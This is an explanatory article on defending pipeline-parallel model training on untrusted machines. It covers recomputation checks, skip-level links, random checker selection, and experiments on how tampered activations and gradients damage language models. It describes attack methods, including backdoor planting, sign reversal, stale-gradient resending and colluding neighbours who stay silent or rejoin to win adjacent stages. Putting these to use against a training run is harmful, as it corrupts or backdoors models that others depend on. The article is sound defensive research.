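# Detecting tampered activations and gradients in pipeline-parallel training by recomputing them on other untrusted devices

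## Pipeline training on untrusted machines

Pipeline parallelism is a way to train a neural network that is too large for one machine. The operator divides the network's layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and gives each stage to a different device, usually one with a single graphics processor (GPU). Data then moves through the devices in order. In a datacenter, one company owns all the devices. Over the past few years, however, several groups have trained models this way across the internet, on machines that belong to volunteers or to strangers who work for pay. Any of these machines can pass false numbers to its neighbour, which has no obvious way to detect them. One remedy is redundant computation, in which a second device, no more trusted than the first, repeats a stage's work so that the two results can be compared. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the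 machine-learning conference ICML, makes the central proposal of this kind.

### A pipeline of five stages

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, a batch of examples (here, passages of text) goes through all the layers, and the last layer produces a prediction. The loss is a single number that measures the gap between the prediction and the correct answer. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first to find the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the loss. An optimizer then moves each weight a little in that direction.

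Suppose that a model has twenty layers and that five devices hold four layers each. Write θ₃ for the weights of stage 3 and f₃ for the function that its layers compute. In the forward pass, device 3 receives a₂, the output of stage 2, and computes

a₃ = f₃(a₂; θ₃).

It sends a₃, its activation, to device 4. In a language model an activation consists of one long vector for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the text. In the backward pass device 3 receives g₄ = ∂L/∂a₃ from device 4, the derivative of the loss L with respect to the input of stage 4, and makes two things out of it:

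g₃ = (∂a₃/∂a₂)ᵀ g₄  and  w₃ = (∂a₃/∂θ₃)ᵀ g₄.

Device 3 sends the activation gradient g₃ to device 2 and keeps the weight gradient w₃, which the optimizer uses to update θ₃.

| Stage | Holds | Sends forward | Sends backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | layers 1–4 and the table that turns tokens into vectors | a₁ to stage 2 | nothing |
| 2 | layers 5–8 | a₂ to stage 3 | g₂ to stage 1 |
| 3 | layers 9–12 | a₃ to stage 4 | g₃ to stage 2 |
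| 4 | layers 13–16 | a₄ to stage 5 | g₄ to stage 3 |
| 5 | layers 17–20 and the loss computation | nothing | g₅ to stage 4 |

The transfers between pipeline stages are large. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a model with 8.6 billion weights in which a passage of 4,096 tokens, at 5,120 numbers per token, produces an activation of about 671 megabits. A 200-megabit-per-second home connection would need more than three seconds to send it from one stage to the next. Their system therefore confines the activations to a small subspace that all stages share and sends only the coordinates within it, which cuts the traffic about a hundredfold.

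In a naive pipeline, most devices are idle at any given time. While device 3 works on a batch, devices 4 and 5 are waiting for their input, and devices 1 and 2 have nothing to do until the gradients return. Engineers call these gaps bubbles. GPipe, a schedule from 2019, shrinks them by splitting each batch into equal microbatches, so that device 1 can begin the second microbatch while device 2 works on the first. If every stage needs one time slot per microbatch, then M microbatches pass through all five stages in M + 4 slots, and each device works during M of them. The idle share is therefore 4/(M + 4), or 80 percent with one microbatch, 50 percent with four and 20 percent with sixteen. Some idle time always remains because GPipe waits for the whole batch to finish before it updates any weights.

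Asynchronous schedules remove that wait and update the weights after each microbatch. Snewin and Ajanthan report in *Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism* that, with five stages, the weights of stage 1 change four times between a microbatch's forward and backward passes, those of stage 4 change once, and those of stage 5 don't change. This complicates recomputing a stage's work later, because the recomputation must use the version of the weights that produced the original.

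Data parallelism is the other common way to spread training over many machines. Each machine holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and works on different examples. The machines average their weight gradients once per step, so the replicas stay identical. An operator can combine the two methods, for example by putting several devices on stage 3, each with layers 9–12, and sending different microbatches through different devices. Each device then averages gradients only with the others in its stage.

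### Who trains this way

The main attraction of a pipeline is that each participant needs memory for only a slice of the model. Under data parallelism, every participant has to hold the entire model and the optimizer's working data, as Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, and that rules out most privately owned hardware. At four bytes per number, the weights alone of an 8.6-billion-parameter model take 34 gigabytes, while Avraham and colleagues allowed graphics cards with as little as 24 gigabytes of memory.

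Slow connections are less of an obstacle for larger models, which spend a smaller share of their time waiting on the network. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains this with the square-cube law: as layers get wider, the traffic between stages grows in proportion to the width, but the computation inside a stage grows with its square. The article takes the law from SWARM, a design that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023 and that most later systems follow. SWARM keeps a pool of devices for each stage, rather than a fixed line of devices, and picks a route for each microbatch as it goes, sending more work to faster machines and avoiding any that have dropped out. Petals, a volunteer network of the same period, also splits a model among strangers, but it is meant for running and fine-tuning existing models rather than training new ones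 from scratch.

Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, is the most active operator of open pipeline runs. Its first public run, Node0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in September 2025 on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, by Pluralis' count. The second, Pluralis-8B, ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026 with seven stages and 330 contributed machines, and trained on 500 billion tokens of text. Avraham and colleagues report that it reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a datacenter baseline, measured in tokens per unit of pooled computing power, and that its loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a third run, Pluralis-13B, from September 2026, which was a shorter systems test on 62.4 billion tokens.

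At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models overall. The Pluralis-8B run, at 3.1 × 10²² operations, was smaller than the runs in that comparison. Pluralis argues for training over the internet on the grounds that running an otherwise idle gaming card costs its owner only electricity, and that a model meant as a public good should remain trainable even if a government cut off access to rented datacenter GPUs.

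Such a run has to accept machines that its operator cannot inspect. When a machine applies to join, Agora verifies that it runs an unmodified copy of the training program, and the operator can later refuse to renew the credentials of one that misbehaves. But Avraham and colleagues concede that once a machine has joined, the operator has no privileged channel for confirming that it is doing its work. Until recently, activations could at least be observed centrally, because in Pluralis-8B coordinating machines called trainers carried each one from stage to stage. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes the current design, which removes the trainers and has each worker send its output directly to a worker in the next stage.

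Participants may also return false activations to avoid work, without intending to sabotage training. In IOTA, a pipeline system on the Bittensor blockchain network, participants earn a fixed reward for each activation they process. They could therefore profit by returning made-up numbers of the right shape instead of computing the activations. To catch this, separate validators rerun part of the work of randomly chosen participants, who do not know when they are being checked.

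### The attacker

Lu and colleagues first assume that any stage in the pipeline might be malicious, then narrow this assumption in two ways. They exempt the first and last stages, reasoning that whoever starts the training run owns the data and the labels (the correct answers) and will keep those stages on trusted machines. In their concrete attacks, the attacker controls only one stage, whose position can vary, and tampers in only one of the two passes. In the five-stage pipeline, this leaves stages 2, 3 and 4 as suspects, which together send six of the eight values that cross a boundary for each microbatch.

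The attacker receives the correct input but sends a false output. A forward attack falsifies an activation, and a backward attack falsifies an activation gradient. Lu and colleagues also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole framework and most details of the training. This is the right assumption for an open run, because anyone can download its software. A defence therefore cannot depend on secrecy about how it works, and the attacker can calculate the correct output first, then choose a false one that looks plausible in comparison.

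An attacker might want to stop the model from learning, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Both attacks require changing the transmitted values. Lu and colleagues count theft of the training data among the threats to pipeline training, but comparing results would not detect it, because an attacker can try to reconstruct private text from correct activations.

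Of the two restrictions, trusting the ends of the pipeline matches practice fairly well. In Pluralis-8B outsiders could join only the five middle stages, though Avraham and colleagues justify this by the need for stable, fast machines at the ends, not by distrust. *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes monitoring stages statistically, makes the same assumption about the ends. The restriction to a single attacker is harder to defend. Agora's records allow for several machines under one contributor's account, and an open run has no economic barrier to one person registering many. This is a serious problem for a scheme in which neighbouring devices check each other, because two neighbours under the same control can confirm each other's false results.

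### Why averaging does not help

A large literature on distributed training studies malicious participants, called Byzantine, which may send anything. Nearly all of it concerns data parallelism, where machines compute gradients for the same weights on different examples. If five machines report gradients of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8 and −50 for one weight, the average is −9.24, which would push the weight hard in the wrong direction. The median is 0.9, so using it instead leaves the false report with almost no effect. More refined methods use voting, trim outliers or compare whole vectors. All of these methods depend on the honest machines estimating the same quantity, so that their reports cluster and a false report has to fall outside the cluster to do real damage.

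In a pipeline, device 3 receives only one a₂ for each microbatch, from a single sender, so it has no cluster of values to compare it with. It therefore can't detect a false a₂ that resembles a real one. Lu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends a vector of zeros, which they say the next device would have to accept, but a one-line rule could reject zeros.

Earlier activations are a poor reference for checking a₂. Each activation represents a particular passage of text and should differ from the activation for the next passage, whereas weight gradients are estimates of a shared quantity. Lu and colleagues note that activations vary more with the data than gradients do, so defences built around an average value would harm accuracy. Replacing a₂ with the mean of many activations would discard the text that the model is supposed to learn from.

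If a₂ is false, devices 3, 4 and 5 compute correctly on a false input, and everything they send is also wrong. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect, and warn that the error can grow until it becomes visible several stages later, at a machine that computed correctly. A pipeline also has more transfers to guard. A data-parallel worker exchanges values with the others once per step, while the five-stage pipeline makes eight transfers per microbatch, or thirty-two for a batch of four microbatches.

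Lu and colleagues rest part of their case on the claim that most people who start such a run can afford only one pipeline. That is no longer true of the larger runs. In Pluralis-8B, each middle stage had a median of about fifteen workers. These replicas mostly do not bring the old defences back, because the replicas of a stage process different microbatches and their correct outputs differ. A robust average over weight gradients is still possible within each stage, and Dolatabadi and colleagues regard it as a useful complement, but it guards against false weight gradients, not false activations. Suppose one of fifteen equally fast workers in stage 2 falsifies its activations and reports its own weight gradients truthfully. The routing spreads its output over all the workers of stage 3, so about one in fifteen of the inputs each of them receives is false. Their weight gradients all shift by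 roughly the same amount, and no outlier appears among them. The operator could detect the false activations by sending the same microbatch to two workers in stage 2 and comparing their outputs, but this duplicates the computation instead of averaging gradients.

Lu and colleagues propose checking a stage's output by recomputing it on another device. Given the input a₂ and the weights θ₃, only one value of a₃ is correct, apart from small rounding differences, and any device that holds the same layers can recompute it. This provides the second value that a pipeline otherwise lacks. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers have long run critical calculations in duplicate, and from Bamboo, a training system in which each machine keeps a copy of its neighbour's layers so that it can take over if the neighbour fails. Lu and colleagues use the copy to test a machine that is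 still running. They have the next stage in the pipeline run the test, even though its owner may be the attacker.

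## What tampered activations and gradients do to training

The damage that false values do determines how soon such a test has to run and how many of them it can safely miss. Lu and colleagues measured the damage from two simple attacks. In their forward attack, the malicious stage computes its activation correctly and then reverses the sign of every number in it, so device 3 of the five-stage pipeline would send −a₃ instead of a₃. In their backward attack, the stage replaces its activation gradient with random noise of the same shape, drawing each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both attacks are meant only to stop the model from learning. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) instead used a single intermediate stage to plant a backdoor.

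Within one microbatch, a false activation usually spreads further than a false gradient. Through the cascading effect, a false a₂ corrupts seven of the microbatch's eight transfers (all but a₁) and all five weight gradients. If device 3 falsifies g₃ instead, only g₃, g₂ and the weight gradients of stages 1 and 2 are false. This harms the later stages indirectly, over many iterations, as the first two stages' weights get worse and their activations become less useful.

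### Perplexity at different attack rates

Lu and colleagues attacked existing language models during fine-tuning (further training on new text). They split each model across six machines with a mix of graphics cards and used batches of four passages. The texts came from Wikipedia articles (wikitext2), abstracts of scientific papers (arxiv) and web pages (openwebtext). The attack rate, the share of iterations in which the attacker tampers, was 0.3 or 0.7. According to the first version of their paper, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), a further set of forward attacks on two of the three datasets used a rate of 0.5.

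The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 40 means the model's next-token predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Clean | Forward, 0.3 | Forward, 0.5 | Forward, 0.7 | Backward, 0.3 | Backward, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, wikitext2 | 29.8 | 24.8 | – | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
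| OPT-350M, arxiv | 22.6 | 20.9 | 602 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, openwebtext | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,564 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT2-1.5B, wikitext2 | 40.1 | 56.4 | – | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT2-1.5B, arxiv | 35.3 | 28.9 | 185 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT2-1.5B, openwebtext | 53.4 | 989 | 2,435 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At a rate of 0.7, eleven of the twelve attacked models ended with more than seven times the clean perplexity. The exception is OPT-350M on wikitext2, where reversing signs raised perplexity only from 30 to 52. On openwebtext, the same attack raised the model's perplexity from 41 to 3,578. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they give a single figure for each setting, so chance is hard to rule out.

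The harm is not proportional to the attack rate. At an attack rate of 0.3, seven of the twelve attacked models scored better than the clean one. For OPT-350M on openwebtext, sign reversal did no visible harm at 0.3 and almost all of its harm by 0.5. But no single rate is safe for all models, because GPT2-1.5B's score on the same dataset had already risen from 53 to 989 at 0.3.

Lu and colleagues overstate these results in their summary, writing that perplexity usually rises at least tenfold and exceeds 200 times the original at a rate of 0.7. At that rate, perplexity does rise at least tenfold for ten of the twelve models, but the largest multiple in their table is 87. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* also claims that backward attacks raise perplexity at least sevenfold, which matches the figures at 0.7, where the smallest multiple is 7.8. Lu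 and colleagues understate the greatest improvement from their recovery method, putting it at 74.6 times when their figures for OPT-350M on openwebtext give 102.

Lu and colleagues point to overfitting to explain why tampering sometimes seemed to help. A model trained for a long time on limited text starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text. The usual precaution is dropout, which sets some values to zero at random during training. They had switched dropout off so that a copied stage would produce the same output as the original, and occasional false values may have had a similar effect to dropout. They did not test this by running attacks with dropout on.

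The explanation is plausible, because the clean models were far from the best that this training could produce. With the recovery method, which skips some layers when it detects an attack, GPT2-1.5B reached a perplexity of 19 on arxiv, compared with 35 for the clean model. Under sign reversal at a rate of 0.3, GPT2-1.5B scored 29 on arxiv, which is better than 35 but much worse than 19. So tampering at that rate may well have done harm even where the scores were better than those of the clean models.

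At the higher rates, the damage seems to reach a ceiling. On arxiv, OPT-350M ended at 1,383.8 under reversed activations and at 1,384.2 under random gradients, although the two attacks have little in common. On openwebtext, it ended near 3,570 three times, at two different rates. This is probably because the model had stopped using the preceding text and was predicting each token by how common it is, a state in which more tampering does little further damage.

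Lu and colleagues used the forward attack in their later tests "for its greater impact", but it had a greater impact on only one of the two models. For GPT2-1.5B, the forward attack did more harm than the backward attack in all six comparisons at equal rates. For OPT-350M, the backward attack did more harm in all six, though the difference was very small in two. A defence that checks only activations would therefore miss an equally damaging attack on gradients.

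### Which manipulations wreck a run

Dolatabadi and colleagues tried a much wider range of manipulations on a model trained from scratch. They split a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 design into 16 stages with eight workers each, 128 in all. Every worker in the first stage and the last two was honest, and about a quarter of the workers in the other stages were malicious. The malicious workers began to attack, six at a time, after 1,000 clean steps of a 5,000-step run.

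They ran every attack with no defence, in addition to the runs with their monitoring system, SENTINEL. The table gives the final loss of the undefended runs on held-out text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The clean loss of 3.82 corresponds to a perplexity of 46, and a loss of 7.78 to about 2,400.

| What the attacker sends | In place of activations | In place of activation gradients |
|---|---|---|
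| The true value (no attack) | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| All zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| All ones | 7.78 | 10.63 |
| Standard normal noise | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| The true value with every sign reversed | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| The true value with 1% of signs flipped at random | 4.67 | 3.98 |
| The true value with 30% of signs flipped at random | 4.57 | 3.93 |
| Its own output from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |
| The true value plus random noise | 3.89 | 10.81 |
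| Noise with a mean and spread similar to the true value's | 7.68 | 4.22 |

The runs on two other datasets, FineWeb and OpenWebText, show the same pattern. Small differences in the table mean little, since two clean runs on FineWeb, one with the monitor and one without, differed by 0.02. The increase of about 0.07 from adding noise to activations is probably real, because similar increases appear on all three datasets.

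Replacing activations with zeros is the most destructive attack in the table. The resulting loss of 11.76 is what a model gets by guessing uniformly among the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Replacing gradients with zeros barely affects training, because the zeros don't push the earlier stages in a wrong direction. Those stages learn nothing from the tampered microbatch but still learn from the honest workers' microbatches.

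Dolatabadi and colleagues give two reasons to expect more harm from false activations than from false gradients: they affect more of the pipeline, and activations are orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, which leaves room for larger distortions. About half of the results in the table fit this expectation. All ones, standard normal noise and added noise did more harm as gradients than as activations, because a random number around 1 is ordinary for an activation but enormous for a gradient. Training used gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales down oversized weight gradients, but it did not prevent the harm in these runs.

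However, size cannot explain the damage from old gradients. Sending a gradient from 100 steps earlier raised the loss to 10.16, even though it was a real gradient and presumably about the right size. It had been computed from different text and older weights. A participant who only wanted to avoid work could ruin the run this way, since resending an old result requires no new computation and looks normal. Returning zeros in the backward pass would also avoid work but would do little damage.

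Sign reversal, the forward attack that was so damaging in Lu and colleagues' experiment, is among the mildest manipulations of activations here, raising perplexity from 46 to about 61. Randomly flipping only 1 percent of the signs raised it to about 107. This may be because a complete reversal is predictable, so the later stages can learn to handle both versions of the input, but they cannot learn to undo random flips.

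The two experiments also differ in how much honest data reaches the model. In Lu and colleagues' single pipeline, at a rate of 0.7, most weight updates come entirely from iterations with tampering. Dolatabadi and colleagues' workers form eight parallel pipelines that average their weight gradients. Six attackers in random positions would affect 4.4 of the eight pipelines on average, so honest microbatches still contribute to nearly every update. This difference is only a partial explanation, because the experiments also differ in model, data and training stage.

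The size and strangeness of a distortion do not reliably predict its harm. Noise that roughly imitates the mean and spread of real activations raised the loss to 7.68, almost as high as activations of all ones did. A receiving device that checked only the mean and spread could easily miss this noise, although SENTINEL's more elaborate statistics did catch it. Recomputing the activation would expose it immediately.

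### How quickly a check must act

Both tables report results after thousands of steps, most of them open to attack, so they do not show how much damage a short burst would do. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that some attacks can damage training "within just a few iterations", and argue on that basis against checking only random samples of the work. Their defended runs do not show how much delay is tolerable, because SENTINEL kept the values it flagged out of the updates even before it banned the attacker. It typically took about six iterations to ban an attacker who reversed or replaced activations, but it substituted average gradients on the affected microbatches as soon as it flagged them.

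There may be less time to catch tampering when training from scratch than Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest. Their plotted runs on wikitext2 last about 3,000 iterations. If the runs in the table were as long, OPT-350M went through some 900 tampered iterations at a rate of 0.3 and still ended with a better score than the clean model. But fine-tuning uses small steps. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 0.000005, while Dolatabadi and colleagues started at 0.0006, 120 times as large. With similar optimizers, one tampered step early in training from scratch could move the weights as far as a hundred in fine-tuning.

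To be safe, a check therefore has to finish before a false value changes any weights. GPipe updates weights at the end of each batch, so a device can check an activation while later stages are already working on it, and the operator can still discard the batch if the check fails. If several replicas of a stage average their weight gradients, the check has to finish before the averaging, or one false microbatch will alter every replica. Asynchronous schedules leave much less time for checks.

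A check that finishes later can still identify an attacker, but then the operator has to undo the damage. That requires saved copies of the weights and the optimizer's state from before the attack. The optimizer's state is needed because optimizers such as AdamW, which Dolatabadi and colleagues used, keep running averages of past gradients. A false gradient in those averages continues to distort updates after the attacker has stopped.

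## Checking a stage's output by recomputing it on the next device

In Lu and colleagues' method, a device that receives an activation first repeats the computation that should have produced it, and runs its own layers only if the two results agree. This stops a false activation at the first device it reaches, before it can change any weights.

Each device therefore holds two sets of layers. In the five-stage pipeline, device 4 has its own layers 13–16 and a copy of layers 9–12, which stage 3 runs. The idea of copying layers comes from *Bamboo* (2022), in which each device copies the stage after it and can run that copy on its own output without any extra transfer. Lu and colleagues instead have each device copy the stage before it, because the device has to accept or reject that stage's output.

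### The two conditions

To recompute stage 3, device 4 needs a₂, which an ordinary pipeline sends only to device 3. Lu and colleagues have device 3 pass on its input together with its output. Write x₃ for the input that device 3 reports, and θ₃′ for the weights in device 4's copy of stage 3. Device 4 runs the copied layers on x₃ and tests the output condition:

f₃(x₃; θ₃′) = a₃.

This is not enough by itself, because x₃ comes from the device under suspicion. An attacker can make up an input, run it through the layers correctly and send both. The remedy is the skip-level link, a direct connection over which device 2 sends a₂ to device 4 as well as to device 3. Device 4 can then test the input condition:

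x₃ = a₂.

In general, device i accepts the activation aᵢ₋₁ only if

xᵢ₋₁ = aᵢ₋₂  and  fᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁; θ′ᵢ₋₁) = aᵢ₋₁.

If either condition fails, device i alerts the initiator (whoever started the run), who can repeat the iteration with the same data. The five-stage pipeline needs three such checks. Device 3 checks stage 2 using a₁ from device 1, device 4 checks stage 3 using a₂ from device 2, and device 5 checks stage 4 using a₃ from device 3. Stages 1 and 5 don't need checks because the initiator keeps them on trusted machines.

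Once the skip-level link exists, detection no longer requires the reported input x₃. Device 4 could run the copied layers on the a₂ it received from device 2 and compare the result with a₃. This comparison alone would reject the same false activations. The reported input mainly helps to show where a disagreement began. Lu and colleagues omit it in a variant they use for recovering from attacks, in which a trusted server carries the activations.

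In the IOTA training system, participants upload their activations to shared storage, according to Quinque and colleagues. A validator can therefore also get an input that the suspect has not chosen by taking it from the previous stage's upload.

### A worked example

Suppose each activation is a single number. Stage 1 doubles its input, stage 2 adds 3, stage 3 multiplies by 4, stage 4 subtracts 5, and stage 5 compares the result with the correct answer. If the data is 5, the activations in an honest run are 10, 13, 52 and 47.

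All three checks pass. Device 3 receives (10, 13) from device 2 and 10 from device 1, and computes 10 + 3 = 13. Device 4 receives (13, 52) from device 3 and 13 from device 2, and computes 4 × 13 = 52. Device 5 receives (52, 47) from device 4 and 52 from device 3, and computes 52 − 5 = 47.

Now let device 3 be the attacker. The table gives the values that device 4 has to work with.

| What device 3 does | a₂ over the skip-level link | Reported input x₃ | Output sent | Device 4's recomputation, 4 × x₃ | Result |
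|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 13 | 13 | 52 | 52 | Accepts |
| Reverses the sign | 13 | 13 | −52 | 52 | Alert: output condition fails |
| Reverses the sign and reports an input to match | 13 | −13 | −52 | −52 | Alert: input condition fails |
| Resends its pair from the previous microbatch | 13 | 7 | 28 | 28 | Alert: input condition fails |

Without the skip-level link, device 4 would accept the −52 because it came with a matching input. It would subtract 5 and send −57, which device 5 would also accept, since −52 − 5 is −57. The check would pass on every device after the attacker, even though the calculations started from a false number.

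In a real network, finding an input that produces a chosen output is much harder than dividing by four. But an attacker who only wants to do damage can use any wrong input, as long as the output follows from it. Resending an old input-output pair is even easier. GPipe keeps the weights fixed within a batch, so a pair from the previous microbatch still satisfies the output condition. If the check lacked the skip-level link, a participant could pass it this way and collect a reward without working.

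### Why detection should be certain

Lu and colleagues call their method a "100% detection strategy", a figure they argued for but did not measure. Their experiments cover the attacks and the recovery. They explain that they did not test the detector separately because they had already "logically proven" that it works, and they report neither a detection rate nor a number of false alarms. In their argument they mostly describe the check, but the missing steps are easy to supply.

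Suppose device k is the only attacker. Everything before it is correct, so device k+1 receives the true aₖ₋₁ over the skip-level link from device k−1. Device k sends a reported input and an output to device k+1, and a second copy of the output to device k+2. The input condition requires the reported input to equal aₖ₋₁, and the output condition then requires the output to equal fₖ(aₖ₋₁; θₖ), which is the true aₖ. Device k+1 therefore has the true aₖ and reports it to device k+2, which compares it with the copy sent directly by device k and raises the alert if they differ. Device k's values are accepted only if all three are true.

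The argument holds whatever the false values look like. A change to a single number in a long vector fails the comparison, as does a reversed sign or a change meant to plant a backdoor. Knowing how the check works does not help the attacker. The attacker can still raise a false alert about an honest neighbour, which wastes time but does not corrupt the model.

This method depends on two honest devices getting exactly the same result from the same computation. Different graphics cards round differently, so a practical check has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an attacker can hide a change that is smaller than the tolerance. The copied layers must also stay identical to the originals throughout the run. If device 4's copy of stage 3 multiplied by 4.1 instead of 4, the device would compute 53.3 and reject an honest 52.

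Every device also has to run its check on every microbatch, since an attacker who knew where a check was skipped would tamper only there. The network must deliver the skip-level values unaltered and carry each alert to the initiator without routing it through the attacker's machine.

The remaining assumption is that there is only one attacker. Lu and colleagues do not restate this when they present the detector, but when they analyze an alert, they consider only cases in which one stage is at fault.

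The argument also works for any number of attackers, provided that no two of them are neighbours. Each malicious device then sits between two honest devices. The one before it sends the true input over the skip-level link, and the one after it runs the check. In the five-stage pipeline, attackers at stages 2 and 4 could not get a false activation past the checks, even if they worked together.

### A checker that stays silent

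An attacker who controls devices 2 and 3 can defeat the scheme. Suppose device 2 receives 10 and sends 20 instead of 13, both to device 3 and over the skip-level link to device 4. Device 3 checks stage 2 and should raise an alert because 10 + 3 is not 20, but the attacker controls it, so it raises none. It multiplies 20 by 4, as its own stage requires, and sends the pair (20, 80) to device 4.

| Check | Reported input and skip-level value | Recomputed and received output | Result |
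|---|---|---|---|
| Device 3 checks stage 2 | 10 and 10 | 13 and 20 | Mismatch, but no alert |
| Device 4 checks stage 3 | 20 and 20 | 80 and 80 | Accepts |
| Device 5 checks stage 4 | 80 and 80 | 75 and 75 | Accepts |

Stage 5 then computes the loss from 75 instead of 47, so the backward pass starts from a wrong number. No later check could have caught the error, because only device 3 holds a copy of stage 2's layers. Device 3 sent correct results for its own computation, so anyone who checked its output would find no error.

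The two attackers can feed any value into stage 3, but device 4 still ensures that stage 3's output is correct for that value. This gives little protection, since they could replace a₂ with zeros or noise and corrupt every later activation. Lu and colleagues' trusted server would not stop them either, because it only forwards activations and leaves the recomputation to the stages.

Duplicating a stage's computation guarantees detection if the second computation runs on a trusted machine, but in this design it runs on another untrusted device. Dolatabadi and colleagues, who favour statistical monitoring on a trusted machine, therefore concede too much to this design when they accept that full duplication guarantees detection and object only to its overhead.

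Earlier work on paying strangers for computation treated collusion as a more serious problem. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (2020) calls it the key challenge for systems that rely on running each computation twice, and criticizes a protocol that compares two results without considering collusion.

A checker can also miss tampering because it skips its checks to save work. If tampering is rare, this will probably never be discovered. TrueBit, a verification system discussed in *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market*, occasionally introduces deliberate errors and rewards the verifiers who find them. In the five-stage pipeline, the trusted device 1 could test device 3 by sending it a wrong value over the skip-level link. Such tests would expose a checker that skips its checks, but a colluding checker could pass them by reporting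 every planted error and ignoring only its accomplice's errors.

### The chance that two attackers are neighbours

If two attackers land at random among m middle stages, the chance that they are adjacent is 2/m, because m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs of positions are adjacent. With six middle stages, five of the fifteen pairs are adjacent, so the chance is one in three. Lu and colleagues ran their experiments on six machines, which leaves four middle stages, so the chance is one in two.

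For b attackers, the chance that at least two are adjacent is 1 − C(m − b + 1, b)/C(m, b), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n.

| Middle stages | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 40% | 90% |
| 6 | 33% | 80% |
| 14 | 14% | 40% |
| 30 | 7% | 19% |

Longer pipelines are safer against a fixed number of attackers, but these figures assume that attackers cannot influence which stages they get. If participants can choose their stage, two attackers will choose neighbouring ones. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a system that assigns machines to stages at random and does not tell them which stage they have. The system is meant to prevent participants from collecting the whole model, but random assignment would also make it harder for attackers to get neighbouring stages.

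Even when stage numbers are hidden, two accomplices can tell whether they are neighbours by checking whether the values one sends match the values the other receives. If they aren't neighbours, they can leave and rejoin under new names. With six middle stages, each attempt has a one-in-three chance of making them neighbours, so the chance of succeeding within five attempts is 87 percent. Long and colleagues worry about the same manoeuvre being used for theft, but a thief has to visit every stage in turn, while defeating a neighbour check requires only holding two adjacent stages at the same time.

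An operator can make these attempts harder by requiring newcomers to compute gradients honestly over many consecutive iterations before their work counts, as Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. The influence of someone with many false identities then depends on their computing power. Two attackers looking for adjacent places would have to do a period of honest work for every new attempt.

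*Bamboo* has a similar weakness in its protection against crashes. If two consecutive machines disappear together, a stage's layers and their only copy are lost. Machines in the same datacenter zone tend to disappear at the same time, so Bamboo takes neighbours from different zones. Giving neighbouring stages to unrelated owners would be the equivalent precaution against collusion. Long and colleagues mention a similar rule that lets each participant hold places in only one stage, but it works only if the operator can tell participants apart.

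### Choosing the checker at random

With a fixed checker for each stage, two colluding attackers can tamper undetected for the rest of the run when one is assigned to check the other. With six middle stages, the chance of this is one in three, and otherwise they can never tamper safely. Drawing a new checker for every result makes them risk detection each time they tamper, as long as the draw comes after the attacker has committed to a value.

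A device commits to its output by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to a different output. The initiator picks a checker at random only after the hash is published. Suppose one of six middle devices tampers, and the checker is picked from the other five, one of which is an accomplice. The attacker has a one in five chance of escaping each check, and about a one in ten million chance of escaping ten in a row.

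The order matters because colluders could otherwise tamper only when they knew they would not be caught. *SERENE* (2024), which studies replicating tasks across untrusted servers, assumes that colluders give a false answer only when they have enough accomplices in the group to win the vote. If the initiator announced the checker in advance, the attacker in this example could tamper with one result in five without risking detection.

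Gorbunov and colleagues tested random checkers in data-parallel training, where any participant can check any other. After every step, a joint random draw picked one or more validators and assigned each a participant whose gradient it had to recompute. Participants had already published hashes of their gradients. In one experiment with an image classifier, seven of the sixteen participants were malicious, and malicious validators never accused anyone. The honest validators still usually got all seven banned within 150 steps of the start of the attack. This is plausible, since with one validator per step and uniform draws, removing all seven would take about 37 steps on average.

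That result does not apply directly to a single pipeline, because a randomly chosen device can check stage 3 only if it has stage 3's layers. If any middle device might have to check any other, each would need nearly the whole model, which would remove the main advantage of a pipeline.

This kind of checking is easier in runs with many workers per stage. In Pluralis-8B, any of the roughly fourteen other workers in a typical middle stage could have checked a worker's output without holding extra copied layers. The initiator would only have to send the chosen worker the input and the committed output.

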